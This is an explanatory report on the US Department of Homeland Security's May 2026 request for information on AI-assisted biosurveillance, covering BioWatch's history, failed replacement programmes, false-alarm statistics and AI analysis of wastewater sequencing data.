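# The DHS request for information on AI-powered biosurveillance (May 2026)

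## What DHS asked for and what it already runs

Biosurveillance means gathering and interpreting data to find and track biological threats to people, animals, plants or the environment. Biodetection is the part of biosurveillance that involves testing physical samples, such as air, water or blood, for an organism or toxin. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already does both, using air samplers in large cities and a centre that pools reports from many sources. On 18 May 2026, it issued a request for information about what else is available on the market.

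DHS's procurement office issued the notice, *Biosurveillance and Biological Detection Capabilities Request for Information* (number 70RSAT26RFI000019), for the department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate (S&T). Responses were due by 5 p.m. Eastern on 5 June, 18 days after the notice was issued, and were limited to 20 pages, including diagrams. DHS would not answer questions about the request or pay for responses or demonstrations. It did not commit to buying anything, and said a formal solicitation might or might not follow.

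A request for information (RFI) comes at the start of American government purchasing. Federal purchasing rules require agencies to study the market before they write new requirements documents or invite offers above a set value, and the current text, the *FAR Overhaul*, also encourages exchanges with industry. An RFI is one such exchange. The agency describes a problem, companies and laboratories describe what they have, and the agency uses the answers to decide what, if anything, to ask for. To buy something, it must issue a separate document with firm requirements and criteria for choosing a winner. Vendors respond to this notice by email, and it contains no scoring criteria or test, so a response is not evidence that a vendor's product works. Companies that don't respond can still bid later. DHS filed the notice under codes for research and development, which is consistent with its interest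 in prototypes as well as working products.

### The text of the request

DHS describes what it wants in an eight-page attachment, *Biosurveillance and Biological Detection Capabilities*. It covers five capability areas and lists examples for each.

| Capability area | What it covers | Examples listed | Examples that name AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological threats | Finding and identifying agents already on a list | 6 | None |
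| Unknown or anomalous activity | Noticing abnormal conditions without a predefined library of agents | 9 | AI-enabled recognition of biological signals |
| Integrated biosurveillance | Joining data sources into one picture for decision-makers | 10 | AI anomaly analytics |
| Rapid validation and characterization | Confirming a detection near where it happened | 11 | AI-assisted biological validation |
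| Scalable, interoperable ecosystems | Common standards, modular design, security | 12 | Explainable AI |

DHS also mentions AI once in the background, saying it is interested in tools that integrate "Artificial Intelligence-driven analytics, machine learning, and high-performance" (the noun is missing, presumably "computing"). That makes five mentions in eight pages. Neither the title nor any of the 32 questions that respondents have to answer mentions AI. A firm with a portable test for known agents that uses no machine learning could answer every question.

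The press coverage emphasizes AI more than the request does. *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance* (FedScoop) and, three weeks later, *DHS Eyes AI-Driven Biosurveillance to Strengthen Early Warning and Threat Detection* (Bordoloi, 2026) both put AI in the headline. DHS is plainly interested in AI, but the headlines describe only 4 of the 48 listed examples. Most of the rest are sensors, laboratory methods, data standards and dashboards.

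The request lists the 13 possible data sources under integrated biosurveillance: wastewater, clinical records, syndromic surveillance (tracking symptoms and medical visits before diagnosis), genomic surveillance, environmental monitoring, veterinary indicators, agricultural indicators, transportation and mobility, border and travel, supply chains, public safety, emergency call centres, and disruptions to infrastructure. DHS asks each vendor which sources its product needs, but does not say that it holds any of these data or could obtain them for the vendor.

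DHS also draws eight lessons from previous biodetection and biosurveillance efforts, without naming any of them. Future systems should raise fewer false alarms, detect and validate threats faster, combine different kinds of data, support decisions that people can act on, adapt to novel or engineered threats, shorten laboratory confirmation, scale up and work with other systems, and preserve evidence well enough for investigators to trace an attack to its source. DHS also lists difficult operating conditions, including late or incomplete information and an adversary who is trying to hide. It says explicitly that its request is not limited to airborne threats.

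The questions are broad and often practical. DHS asks whether anyone has tested the product in the field, how mature it is, how much training an operator needs, whether it works without a network connection, how long it takes after a first detection to be confident enough to act, and roughly what it costs. Respondents have 20 pages for 32 questions, or less than two-thirds of a page per question. The full question on accuracy is "What are the false positive and false negative characteristics?" DHS prescribes no test conditions or sample sizes for the answer, and a company could reply without giving any error rates. DHS also does not ask what data a model was trained on, how it performed on events outside that data, or how a system would protect privacy.

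### What "accurate" means here

Three measures are the most useful for judging an answer to that accuracy question. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real events, and it matters most to an official who must decide whether to believe an alarm.

Positive predictive value depends on how rare the real event is, which a vendor's laboratory figures don't include. Field staff for BioWatch, the DHS programme that samples city air, collect filters from more than 600 sampling units every day of the year, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026). At one filter per unit, that is about 219,000 filters a year. A hypothetical test that never misses a contaminated filter and wrongly flags one clean filter in 10,000 (99.99% specificity)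 would produce about 22 false alarms a year. If a real attack came once a decade and showed up on a single filter, ten years would bring about 219 false alarms and one true alarm, a positive predictive value of under half a percent.

The same calculation can be done with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alarm is if there is a real event than if there is none. The ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 1 ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000. An alarm from this test is therefore very strong evidence, but the starting odds were about one contaminated filter in 2.19 million, and multiplying them by 10,000 raises them only to about 1 in 219. A buyer therefore learns rather little from a specificity figure unless the vendor also states how many decisions the system makes in a year, and DHS did not ask for that number.

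The request itself confuses sensitivity with speed. DHS correctly ties specificity to reducing false positives, but in the next line it gives sensitivity as an example of "timeliness of detection and validation". Sensitivity is the share of real events a system catches, not how soon it catches them. A laboratory culture can be very sensitive even though it takes two days to grow. The two are related in a growing outbreak, where a system that responds to a weaker signal will usually respond sooner, and DHS may have had that in mind. Instrument makers also use "sensitivity" to mean the smallest amount of material a device can detect. A useful vendor answer would therefore state the share of events caught and, separately, the number of hours detection takes.

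DHS also asks each respondent whether its product is signature-based, agent-agnostic, anomaly-based or a hybrid.

Signature-based detection looks for markers of agents already on a list. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, is normally used this way. A positive result identifies the agent, but the method can't find agents that aren't on the list.

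Agent-agnostic detection does not require specifying in advance which organism to look for. A laboratory might read all the genetic material in a sample, or test a patient's blood for the body's reaction to infection.

Anomaly-based detection flags data that depart from an estimated normal pattern, such as more feverish patients in emergency rooms than is usual for the season. It may not involve a biological sample. It can detect the effects of an organism nobody has described, or just as easily a change in how hospitals file reports.

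DHS puts agent-agnostic and anomaly-based methods under one heading, "Detection of Unknown or Anomalous Biological Activity". This can mislead a careless reader, because a company can truthfully claim to sell a product for unknown threats even if that product is software that monitors hospital visits and cannot identify an organism.

### Who does what inside DHS

FedScoop reported that biosurveillance falls under S&T. The research does, in part, but other offices run the systems that already exist.

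The National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) combines biological reports and data from many sources. It belongs to the Office of Health Security. In *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Ashley Grant (2026) described that office as the department's principal medical and public health authority. In a separate June notice, DHS (2026) sought a subscription to data on passenger volumes between the world's airports, for NBIC's biosurveillance work.

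BioWatch draws air through filters in more than 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states, and laboratories test the filters for specific biological agents. DHS says these areas hold roughly a third of the US population. The federal government manages the programme, and state and local staff run it day to day.

S&T develops and assesses technology for others to use. Jeff Cooper, an S&T programme manager, testified at the same hearing as Grant. He described risk models, research on animal diseases such as African swine fever, and work on sensors that could spot prohibited agricultural products at ports of entry. He said the analytical tools are "designed to inform policy and operations, not to set or execute them."

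Until the spring of 2026, BioWatch and NBIC were both in the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office. Accounts of where they went disagree, mostly because a budget proposal and a law issued within a month of each other treated the office differently. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security*, part of the fiscal year 2027 budget that the White House published on 3 April, proposed making CWMD a distinct office within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with NBIC and BioWatch inside it. On 30 April the 2026 appropriations act became law and broke up the office. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) sets out this sequence and notes that the 2027 request does not reflect the resulting transfers. News stories about the budget, such as AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million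 Cut in CISA Programs*, reported the proposal correctly, but BioWatch did not move to CISA.

The act's explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists the transfers in a table. Congress moved NBIC, with $24.0 million, to the Office of the Secretary's account, which also funds the Office of Health Security. This agrees with the June notice. Congress gave S&T $50 million of CWMD's research and development. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received the Biological Support Program, at $83.7 million, and $79.0 million for operational support. BioWatch does not appear in the table, but the grant notice that DHS issued in July places it in the Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Operational Support Directorate of FEMA's Office of Resilience. The notice also bars recipients from spending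 the grant money on research.

By June Congress was treating the break-up as complete. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee asked for a briefing on any further efficiencies gained from dissolving the office. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought some of the moves sensible, such as giving training to FEMA, but argued that replacing an assistant secretary with a coordinator would reduce the work's influence within the department. Congress had seen some of that risk, since it had told the Secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator and to explain within 90 days how DHS would keep CWMD's functions from degrading.

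DHS published the RFI 18 days after the act became law. It describes systems that would connect sensors, laboratories and many streams of data. The directorate asking for these systems runs neither BioWatch's air samplers nor the integration centre, NBIC, and the RFI mentions neither programme. It also names no office that would operate any resulting system. A vendor with a good answer might therefore have to sell to three separate parts of DHS.

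### The reasons for asking

DHS gives its reasons for the request in the first paragraph of the attachment. It says biological threats include naturally occurring pathogens and agents enhanced through biotechnology, including synthetic biology (the design and construction of genetic material). It also says that transport links the world more closely and that more people have access to advanced biological tools. The department concludes that there is "value in reimagining the technologies" that protect the public. It does not estimate how likely an engineered attack is, and it does not mention AI as a source of danger.

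The coverage got that idea from Grant's testimony on 11 February, three months before the RFI, at a hearing on threats to American farming. Grant told the subcommittee that advances in biotechnology and AI had made it easier for states and others to develop and deploy agents that could devastate crops, livestock and food production. The written statement cites no case or study to support this. Its example is a natural pest, the New World screwworm, a parasitic insect that attacks livestock. In January the Office of Health Security ran an exercise in El Paso, with more than 250 participants, on the screwworm's arrival. Matt Allen, of the Department of Agriculture, testified that there was no indication that anyone was spreading it intentionally. The exercise exposed bottlenecks in laboratories. DHS repeatedly asks in the RFI how a product would reduce dependence on central laboratories, and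 the case for at least that request doesn't depend on engineered organisms.

The big sporting events are a weaker explanation. FedScoop linked the RFI to the 2026 World Cup, the celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary and the 2028 Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, and Bordoloi also mentioned the World Cup, but the RFI mentions none of them. DHS was certainly involved in security for the World Cup and the Olympics, since the Senate Appropriations Committee published directives that it report on its planning for both, but those passages contain nothing about biological detection. Responses to the RFI were due on 5 June and the World Cup opened on 11 June, far too soon for market research to lead to a working system in a stadium. Georgetown University and MedStar Health had already arranged to track biological risks during the tournament with wastewater, hospital and health reports from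 the host cities. The Los Angeles Games are two years later, but DHS set no delivery date for those either and only asked vendors how quickly they could deploy "if properly resourced".

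## Detecting known agents: BioWatch and the attempts to replace it

DHS has more than 20 years of experience with the first capability area in its request, finding agents already on a list. It started BioWatch in 2003 in response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people, killing five of them. Collectors were running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement. The department has since tried twice to replace the system and once to upgrade it, but gave up or paused all three efforts before deploying anything. BioWatch still depends on people changing filters by hand.

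### From air to alarm

A BioWatch collector is essentially a vacuum pump that draws air through a filter for 24 hours, trapping particles on it. A field worker then puts in a clean filter and takes the used one to a local public health laboratory, where technicians wash the particles into a liquid, extract the DNA and run PCR.

Each cycle of PCR doubles a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short manufactured pieces of DNA called primers attach at either end of the stretch, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Thirty cycles can in principle turn one copy into about a billion, enough for an instrument to measure. If the stretch isn't in the sample, the primers have nothing to attach to and the signal doesn't rise. A laboratory must therefore know part of an agent's genetic sequence before it can use PCR to test for it.

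BioWatch laboratories run PCR in two rounds, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The laboratories first screen each filter with one test per agent. If a test is positive, they run several more, each for a different stretch of the same agent's DNA. If those are also positive, they declare a "BioWatch Actionable Result", which means that the agent's DNA is on the filter, not that anyone has attacked the city. A local committee of health officials, first responders and others then works with federal agencies to decide whether the public is in danger and what to do.

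Most of the delay comes from waiting for the filter. GAO allows up to 24 hours for sampling, 4 for retrieval and transport, and 8 for laboratory work. An agent that reaches the collector just before a filter change produces a result about 12 hours later, while one that arrives just after a change takes 36. If a release were equally likely at any time of day, the average would be 24 hours. Even an instant laboratory test would leave a worst case of 28 hours, so both replacements changed how the system takes samples as well as how it tests them.

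### Other tests for listed agents

PCR is one of several signature-based methods that a vendor might offer. The typical differences between them are below, though speeds and prices vary a good deal between products.

| Method | Time once the sample is ready | Cost | What the maker must know in advance | Typical causes of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | About one to a few hours | Low per test, moderate for equipment | A stretch of the agent's genetic material | Relatives with the same stretch; dead organisms; dirt that blocks copying |
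| Immunoassay (an antibody that sticks to the agent) | Often under half an hour | Usually the lowest | A molecule on the agent, and an antibody that binds to it | Antibodies that bind to similar molecules; too little material to register |
| Mass spectrometry (weighing the sample's molecules) | Minutes, but often after a day or more of growing a culture | Low per test, high for the instrument | Reference patterns for the agent | Mixed or dirty samples; relatives with nearly the same pattern |
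| Targeted sequencing (copying chosen stretches and reading them letter by letter) | Several hours to more than a day | Usually higher per sample than PCR | Which stretches to copy, and reference sequences to compare them with | Contamination between samples; mistakes in the reference data |

Targeted sequencing can distinguish some related organisms that PCR can't, because the laboratory reads the genetic sequence between the primers instead of only detecting that it is present, but it usually takes longer. In 2015, experts and practitioners told GAO that PCR was the most mature choice for an automated system, and DHS still uses PCR.

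DHS officials told GAO for its report *Biodefense* (2021) that field versions of these tests might not match the sensitivity or specificity of laboratory versions, and that making them sterile and portable added significantly to the cost. A vendor's laboratory figures for a portable product therefore don't really answer DHS's question about accuracy.

### Size, cost and record

BioWatch ran in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025, according to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*. Its budget was nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015 and, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), averaged $76 million a year from 2018 to 2020. That average comes to about $350 a filter, with roughly 600 collectors each using a new filter every day, although the money also pays for planning and training. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition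 2026*, a funding notice from April 2026, offered up to $10 million, but only for field work in 17 areas from May to July, so it is a poor guide to the annual cost.

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 actionable results, or about one a month. GAO found that none was linked to an attack or to any threat to public health, so all were false alarms. If 600 collectors had run every day throughout that period, about one in 17,600 filters would have produced a false alarm. The network was smaller at first, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher, though still very low.

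The laboratories had mostly run the tests correctly. All 149 positives came from the tests for two agents, and most were caused by a harmless relative of one of those agents that lives naturally in the environment. Related bacteria share much of their DNA. If a harmless species carries the stretch that a test copies, PCR will copy it, and the technician will correctly report that the stretch is present, which causes a false alarm when the dangerous species is absent.

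The second round of tests gives less protection against this than one might expect, because the tests' errors can share a cause. If three tests each go wrong once in 100 times for unrelated reasons, all three will go wrong together about once in a million times. But a relative that carries all three stretches of DNA will set off all three tests every time. Adding tests helps only if the laboratory picks stretches that the relatives lack, which requires somebody to have already found and sequenced the relatives in each city's air and soil.

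DHS and its critics have argued over whether to call these results false positives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015), most involved the bacterium that causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever, and its harmless relatives. DHS officials had said that they were not false positives, since the system had detected something real. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the term for all 149. Both uses are defensible, but only the second is much help to a health official deciding whether to hand out antibiotics. DHS asks about false positives in the RFI but doesn't say which meaning it intends. A vendor that counted only laboratory errors could report almost no false positives for a system with BioWatch's record. A more useful answer would give the number of alarms per collector per year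 in ordinary city air and name the related organisms on which the company had tested its product.

BioWatch has also found the real organism. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Detection and Surveillance Programs* (2016), DHS reported that collectors in Denver detected the type of tularaemia bacterium that makes people ill in 2015, during a documented rise in natural cases. This is the best evidence from daily operation that BioWatch can find a dangerous organism in outdoor air, but it also shows that a correct identification doesn't establish that an attack has occurred.

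### What BioWatch can detect

False alarms are easier to count than missed attacks, because there have been no known attacks for BioWatch to detect. DHS told GAO that BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, meaning one that would make 10,000 people ill. GAO concluded that DHS lacked the information to support this claim.

To support it, DHS would first have to determine the smallest amount of an agent that a single collector must be able to detect for the network to catch an attack of that size. It would then have to test whether the collectors met that standard. After 12 years, DHS had done some of the testing but had not set the standard.

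DHS had commissioned four main tests. Army testers at Dugway Proving Ground ran killed agents through the whole system in a chamber, and separately measured how much material survived the filter wash and DNA extraction. Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, another Army laboratory, measured how well the collector trapped particles. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the PCR tests on DNA from the agents, their relatives and other things commonly found in the environment.

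Testers can't release live agents in a city, so they have to rely partly on chambers and substitutes. GAO thought DHS could have done better within those limits. The whole-system test left out the kinds of material in city air that can interfere with detection, and an outdoor demonstration with a harmless substitute didn't vary the concentration in a way that would show the smallest detectable amount.

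DHS also relied on computer models. Sandia National Laboratories had simulated attacks on hypothetical networks with collectors in the best possible places, which may not be where the real ones are. Other models, which DHS used to choose sites, scored a network by the "fraction of population protected", which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. If one simulated attack infects 90,000 people and another infects 10,000, a network that catches only the larger one detects half of the attacks but scores about 90%. DHS's stated aim was to detect attacks above a certain size, so it needed the unweighted share to tell whether a network could do that.

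At the 2016 hearing, the department defended its testing, saying that four independent tests had covered every component and that its quality programme had analysed more than 30,400 samples. GAO had already reviewed that programme and found that its checks used filters with a single concentration of killed agent. The checks could therefore show whether laboratories were performing as well as before, but not how small a release the system would detect.

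In the RFI, DHS asks vendors how mature their products are and whether anyone has tested them in the field. Those questions are sensible, but they wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the fault lay with DHS, which set no performance standard for BioWatch. Any solicitation that follows the RFI will need one.

The Inspector General's 2021 audit examined whether BioWatch was running as intended. It found that 34 of 35 areas had missed daily samples in 2018 and 2019, but the share of samples lost was small. Auditors counted 906 samples lost to power failures, including unplugged units, and 13 lost to vandalism, tampering or theft. With roughly 600 collectors over the 645 days that the data cover, that is about a quarter of one percent. The complaint that 28 states had no coverage is also weaker than it sounds, because DHS put collectors where the most people live.

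More importantly, the auditors found that BioWatch tested for only 6 of the 14 agents in DHS's 2017 threat assessment and had stopped running full-scale exercises with the cities in 2018. Earlier exercises had shown that some laboratories had no backup staff and that key people didn't always hear about a positive result. DHS accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations, which included resuming the exercises and using the latest threat assessment. The shortfall in agents relates to one of the RFI's lessons, that future systems should adapt to new threats. For a signature-based product, adapting means adding an agent and checking the new test against the agent's relatives, so the practical questions are how long that takes and how much it costs.

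### Generation-3: a laboratory in a box

Generation-3 was an attempt to eliminate the need for a field worker to collect samples and drive them to a laboratory. A single machine would collect air, analyse it every four to six hours and send the result over a network. DHS expected results in under six hours and lower labour costs. Testing four to six times a day would also produce, on average, four to six times as many false alarms as testing daily, unless each test were correspondingly more specific.

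DHS began developing the technology in 2003 and invited bids for the first phase of testing in 2008. Five companies responded, and DHS held a demonstration day to test whether their products were as mature as they claimed before awarding contracts to two of them. One of the two machines failed to meet requirements in a later test and went no further. The other went through the full series of tests between May 2010 and June 2011, including component tests, whole-system tests in a chamber and a field trial in one BioWatch city.

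The main problem with Generation-3 was that DHS approved the purchase in October 2009 without fully comparing alternatives or analysing costs and benefits, as GAO reported in 2012. DHS only later commissioned the comparison from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, which delivered it in December 2013. The department read it as showing that the advantages of automation didn't justify the cost of a complete switch, and cancelled Generation-3 in April 2014.

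GAO later compared the testing with eight recommended practices. DHS had fully followed one, partly followed six and not followed one, which was to include the system's future users in designing and testing it. DHS testing officials told GAO that programmes typically underestimate how much testing an off-the-shelf product needs before it suits a government mission. This matters for the RFI's question about maturity, because a product already on sale can still need years of testing for this use. The RFI also asks about cost, but a rough price means little unless the vendor says how many tests a day it covers and the buyer compares it with the cost of the present system.

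### BD21: sensors and anomaly detection

DHS next tried to improve BioWatch in smaller steps. Its Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme looked at "trigger" sensors, which would monitor the air continuously and prompt an immediate test when something changed. A typical trigger shines ultraviolet light on passing particles and detects the ones that glow at certain wavelengths, as biological material does. But pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can glow in the same range. DHS cancelled the programme in September 2018 because of cost and the sensors' high rate of false alarms.

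Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which began the following year, kept the sensors and added software. Networked sensors would send readings to an anomaly detection algorithm, which would compare them with the normal background at that location. An unusual reading would switch on a collector and alert first responders, who would test the sample with a portable device. A laboratory would then confirm the result with PCR, as in BioWatch. DHS hoped to cut the whole process to between 4 and 9 hours. It classed BD21 as a programme costing at least $1 billion over its lifetime.

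The algorithm was the new part, and GAO noted that nobody had used one to detect biological agents in a civilian city before. DHS recorded outdoor background data in 12 areas in 2019. Since there were no recordings of real attacks, the developers added simulated releases to the real background data and used machine learning to train the software on the combination. They collected more outdoor data at one location for a second version, and in November 2020 began recording at two indoor sites around New York for a third. In May 2021, GAO judged that it was too early to say whether the software would reduce false alarms. It wanted DHS to compare the new algorithm with the sensors' built-in software by running both on the same equipment in the same place.

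In 2020, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared possible designs and found a more basic problem with collectors that switch on only when the algorithm raises an alert. If the algorithm misses a release, the laboratory has no sample to test. To use invented numbers, if the algorithm catches 60% of releases and the laboratory catches 90% of those that reach it, the system catches 54%. If the collector runs continuously, the laboratory has a 90% chance of catching any release, and the algorithm affects only how soon the answer comes. The institute found that expected casualties were highest for outdoor designs with alert-only collection and lowest for designs that combined alerts with continuous collection. It also warned that the likely number of false alerts might make alert-only collection unacceptable to the cities that would have to respond.

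DHS responded by planning to start indoors and to keep collecting filters every day until people trusted the software. That was prudent, but it meant that in the near term the system would be much like BioWatch with an additional alarm, without the laboratory savings that were part of the reason for BD21.

The portable tests also had problems. In its independent assessment of the earlier upgrade, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory had recommended leaving them out. It found preparing samples in the field impractical, and it expected the tests to save little time because any major decision would need a laboratory result anyway. At workshops in 2019, health officials and first responders worried that the tests were complicated and that the operator's skill would affect the error rate. They also couldn't tell who would assess an anomaly first. GAO added that DHS hadn't explained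 how BD21's shared picture of events would differ from what NBIC already provided.

In June 2021, a month after GAO's report, DHS's under secretary for management halted BD21 until the department had assessed what capabilities it needed, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. The decision on whether to proceed to development had been due that October. The pause left open whether the algorithm could have worked, because it was not based on a finding that the algorithm had failed. The following February, GAO's Chris Currie was still citing the uncertainty of combining these technologies in places such as train stations and sporting events, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Biothreat Monitoring Improved But Needs Technological Upgrades* (2022).

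BD21 is the closest precedent for the AI products that DHS is asking about, and several of the RFI's questions cover its weak points, including false positives and false negatives, field testing and operator training. A convincing answer would report false alarms from months of operation at a real site of the same kind, with ordinary first responders using the equipment. It would report results on simulated attacks separately, because those show how well the software detects the attacks its developers imagined. AI has improved greatly since 2021, and a modern model might well learn a city's background better than the BD21 prototypes did. But it still couldn't tell a dangerous particle from a harmless one if the sensor readings were the same for both.

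### Whether earlier warning would save lives

DHS justifies BioWatch by arguing that treatment works better before people fall ill. The April 2026 notice cites a 2012 analysis of an anthrax attack in which up to two days would pass before many of those exposed became critically ill. A BioWatch result after 12 to 36 hours would then leave between 12 and 36 hours to start treating people. DHS also cites a 1997 estimate that an attack could cost between $477.7 million and $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. That estimate is a reason to worry about attacks, but it doesn't measure how much of the harm a detector would prevent.

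The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, co-chaired by former Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge, thinks patients arriving at hospitals would probably raise the alarm before BioWatch's filters did, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*. Defense Daily reported that the commission called BioWatch a failure, too slow and aimed at too few threats, and said that BD21 and the other replacements had failed or were failing. The commission wanted the government to find a new way to buy faster technology, and did not argue against biodetection itself.

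DHS has the stronger argument if the two-day figure is about right and officials act at once on a positive result. The second condition is doubtful. GAO found in 2015 that the benefit of faster detection was uncertain, largely because DHS doesn't control how quickly cities respond. The false alarms make a quick response less likely. The Los Angeles Times reported that health authorities disregarded the earlier alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. They were right to, but in a real attack those hours would be subtracted from the 12 to 36. DHS asks vendors how long after a first detection their products give enough confidence to act. An answer that covers only the machine's running time would leave out the hours officials spend deciding whether to believe the result.

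## Detecting unknown or engineered organisms by sequencing

DHS also asks whether a product can detect "previously unknown, engineered, or emerging biological threats", which BioWatch can't do. Two methods could detect them from physical samples without knowing the agent in advance: metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, and host-response tests on patients. Sequencing is further along for monitoring whole cities, mostly through wastewater.

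### From sewage to an alert

Sewage carries genetic material from nearly everyone in a city, including infected people who never see a doctor. At the treatment plant, a sampler usually collects small amounts of incoming wastewater over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the DNA and RNA, and copies the RNA into DNA so that the sequencing machine can read it. The machine produces millions or billions of short sequences called reads. Each read is typically 100 to 300 genetic letters long, compared with about 30,000 for the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Many machines read both ends of each fragment, which gives a "read pair".

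Software removes duplicates and poor-quality reads and compares the rest with libraries of known genomes. Kraken 2, a widely used program, cuts each read into short overlapping strings and looks up which organisms' genomes contain them. Other programs line up the whole read with a known genome and count the mismatches. Analysts can then set aside the human and bacterial reads and examine the viral ones.

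The reads that match nothing are harder to deal with. In *METAGENE-1*, Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) ran Kraken 2 on a large collection of American wastewater reads. About 55% came from bacteria, 2% from viruses and 2% from humans and other complex organisms. The remaining 41% had no match. At that rate, a sample of a billion reads would include 410 million unmatched ones. Presumably almost all of these would come from harmless, uncatalogued microbes, so an analyst can't raise an alarm over every one.

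A sequence is also suspect if it makes up a rising share of the reads from one sample to the next, as a virus spreading through a city should. This can reveal even an organism with no known relatives, but it takes several samples, or several weeks if the laboratory samples weekly. A read can also be suspect because it fits known genomes poorly. It may resemble a virus that infects people but differ from every known strain, or it may join pieces of genetic material that don't occur together in nature. A single read can be enough to show this, but only if the library contains related genomes.

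An unusual sequence can have an innocent explanation. SecureBio Detection (2026), a non-profit group that sequences wastewater, reported finding mumps RNA downstream of an international airport in November 2025. The RNA didn't match the strains circulating in the United States or the vaccine strains used there, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad, so it probably came from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in.

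### What AI adds

*AI-powered analysis of viral metagenomic sequencing data for rapid outbreak investigation*, a January 2026 review, explains that matching reads against a library works poorly for viruses that have diverged far from anything in it. Neural networks trained on many viral genomes can learn broader patterns that related viruses share even where few stretches match exactly. *Artificial Intelligence in Virus Detection*, an October 2026 review, gives the example of LucaProt, which combines a protein's sequence with information about its structure to find distant versions of the enzyme that RNA viruses use to copy themselves. A protein's structure usually changes more slowly than its sequence, so it can reveal a relationship that sequence matching would miss.

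Liu and colleagues trained METAGENE-1, a 7-billion-parameter model with the same basic design as a language model, to predict the next piece of a genetic sequence instead of the next word. Its training data were more than 1.5 trillion genetic letters, mostly from sewage collected in California and Missouri. The researchers then gave it 1,600 labelled reads from each of four batches and tested whether it could pick out reads from viruses that infect humans. It averaged 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is guessing, while the best rival model scored 88.

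That is a good result, but the test's correct answers came from Kraken 2 and a conventional genome library. Ordinary software could therefore already recognise every virus read in the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would recognise a new virus.

A second experiment came closer to anomaly detection. The researchers compared wastewater sequences with human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters, and flagged any sequence that the model predicted badly. The model separated them well, with F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.91 to 0.94. But a new human virus would probably resemble the viruses in the training data much more closely than mouse DNA or random letters do, so it would be harder to flag. The reported figures also suggest that the model flagged almost all the foreign sequences. If so, these F1 scores mean that it wrongly flagged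 more than one in ten ordinary wastewater sequences, or over 100 million in a sample of a billion reads. Liu and colleagues presented this as an early study. A vendor selling a similar detector should state its false flags per billion reads.

Other researchers have tried to identify what a sequence does, whatever organism it came from. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to find antibiotic resistance genes. The simplest probe scored a random resistance gene above a random ordinary gene 89% of the time, and a more flexible probe did so 98% of the time. On simulated short reads, the simplest probe reached 90%.

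But half of those simulated reads came from resistance genes. The share in real sewage is far lower, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem there. The team had not yet tested the probes on real samples. It also tried a probe on sequences generated by another AI model, where the figure was 60%, not much better than chance. That test labelled each sequence by the prompt used to generate it, and nobody had checked in a laboratory what the sequences did, so the low score doesn't settle whether such probes can recognise AI-designed genes.

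The most practical use of AI so far is sorting the alerts. SecureBio Detection gives general-purpose frontier models each flagged read, notes from its other software, a search tool for known sequences and written criteria. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human reviewers' workload by about 80%. The group didn't say how often the models dismiss a read that a person would have kept, and a buyer would need that number.

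The search tool is a sensible precaution. In *GenomeQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks general language models questions about raw DNA, one model classified a viral sequence as bacterial because of its overall chemical composition. Another answer was based on two short patterns that weren't in the sequence. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but an answer based on a database search is still easier to check than one based on a model's own interpretation of the sequence.

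### How many reads it takes

Better software can't find a virus if the sequencer has read none of its genetic material. The expected number of reads from the virus is the total number of reads multiplied by the virus's share of them. With a billion reads and a share of 1 in 100 million, a laboratory should expect 10 reads from the virus.

The actual number of reads varies by chance. If each read is an independent draw, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of getting exactly k reads when λ are expected is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. Suppose the laboratory wants at least three reads before it takes a finding seriously. With 10 expected, the probability of getting zero, one or two is e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50), or about 0.3%, so the laboratory has about a 99.7% chance of finding the virus.

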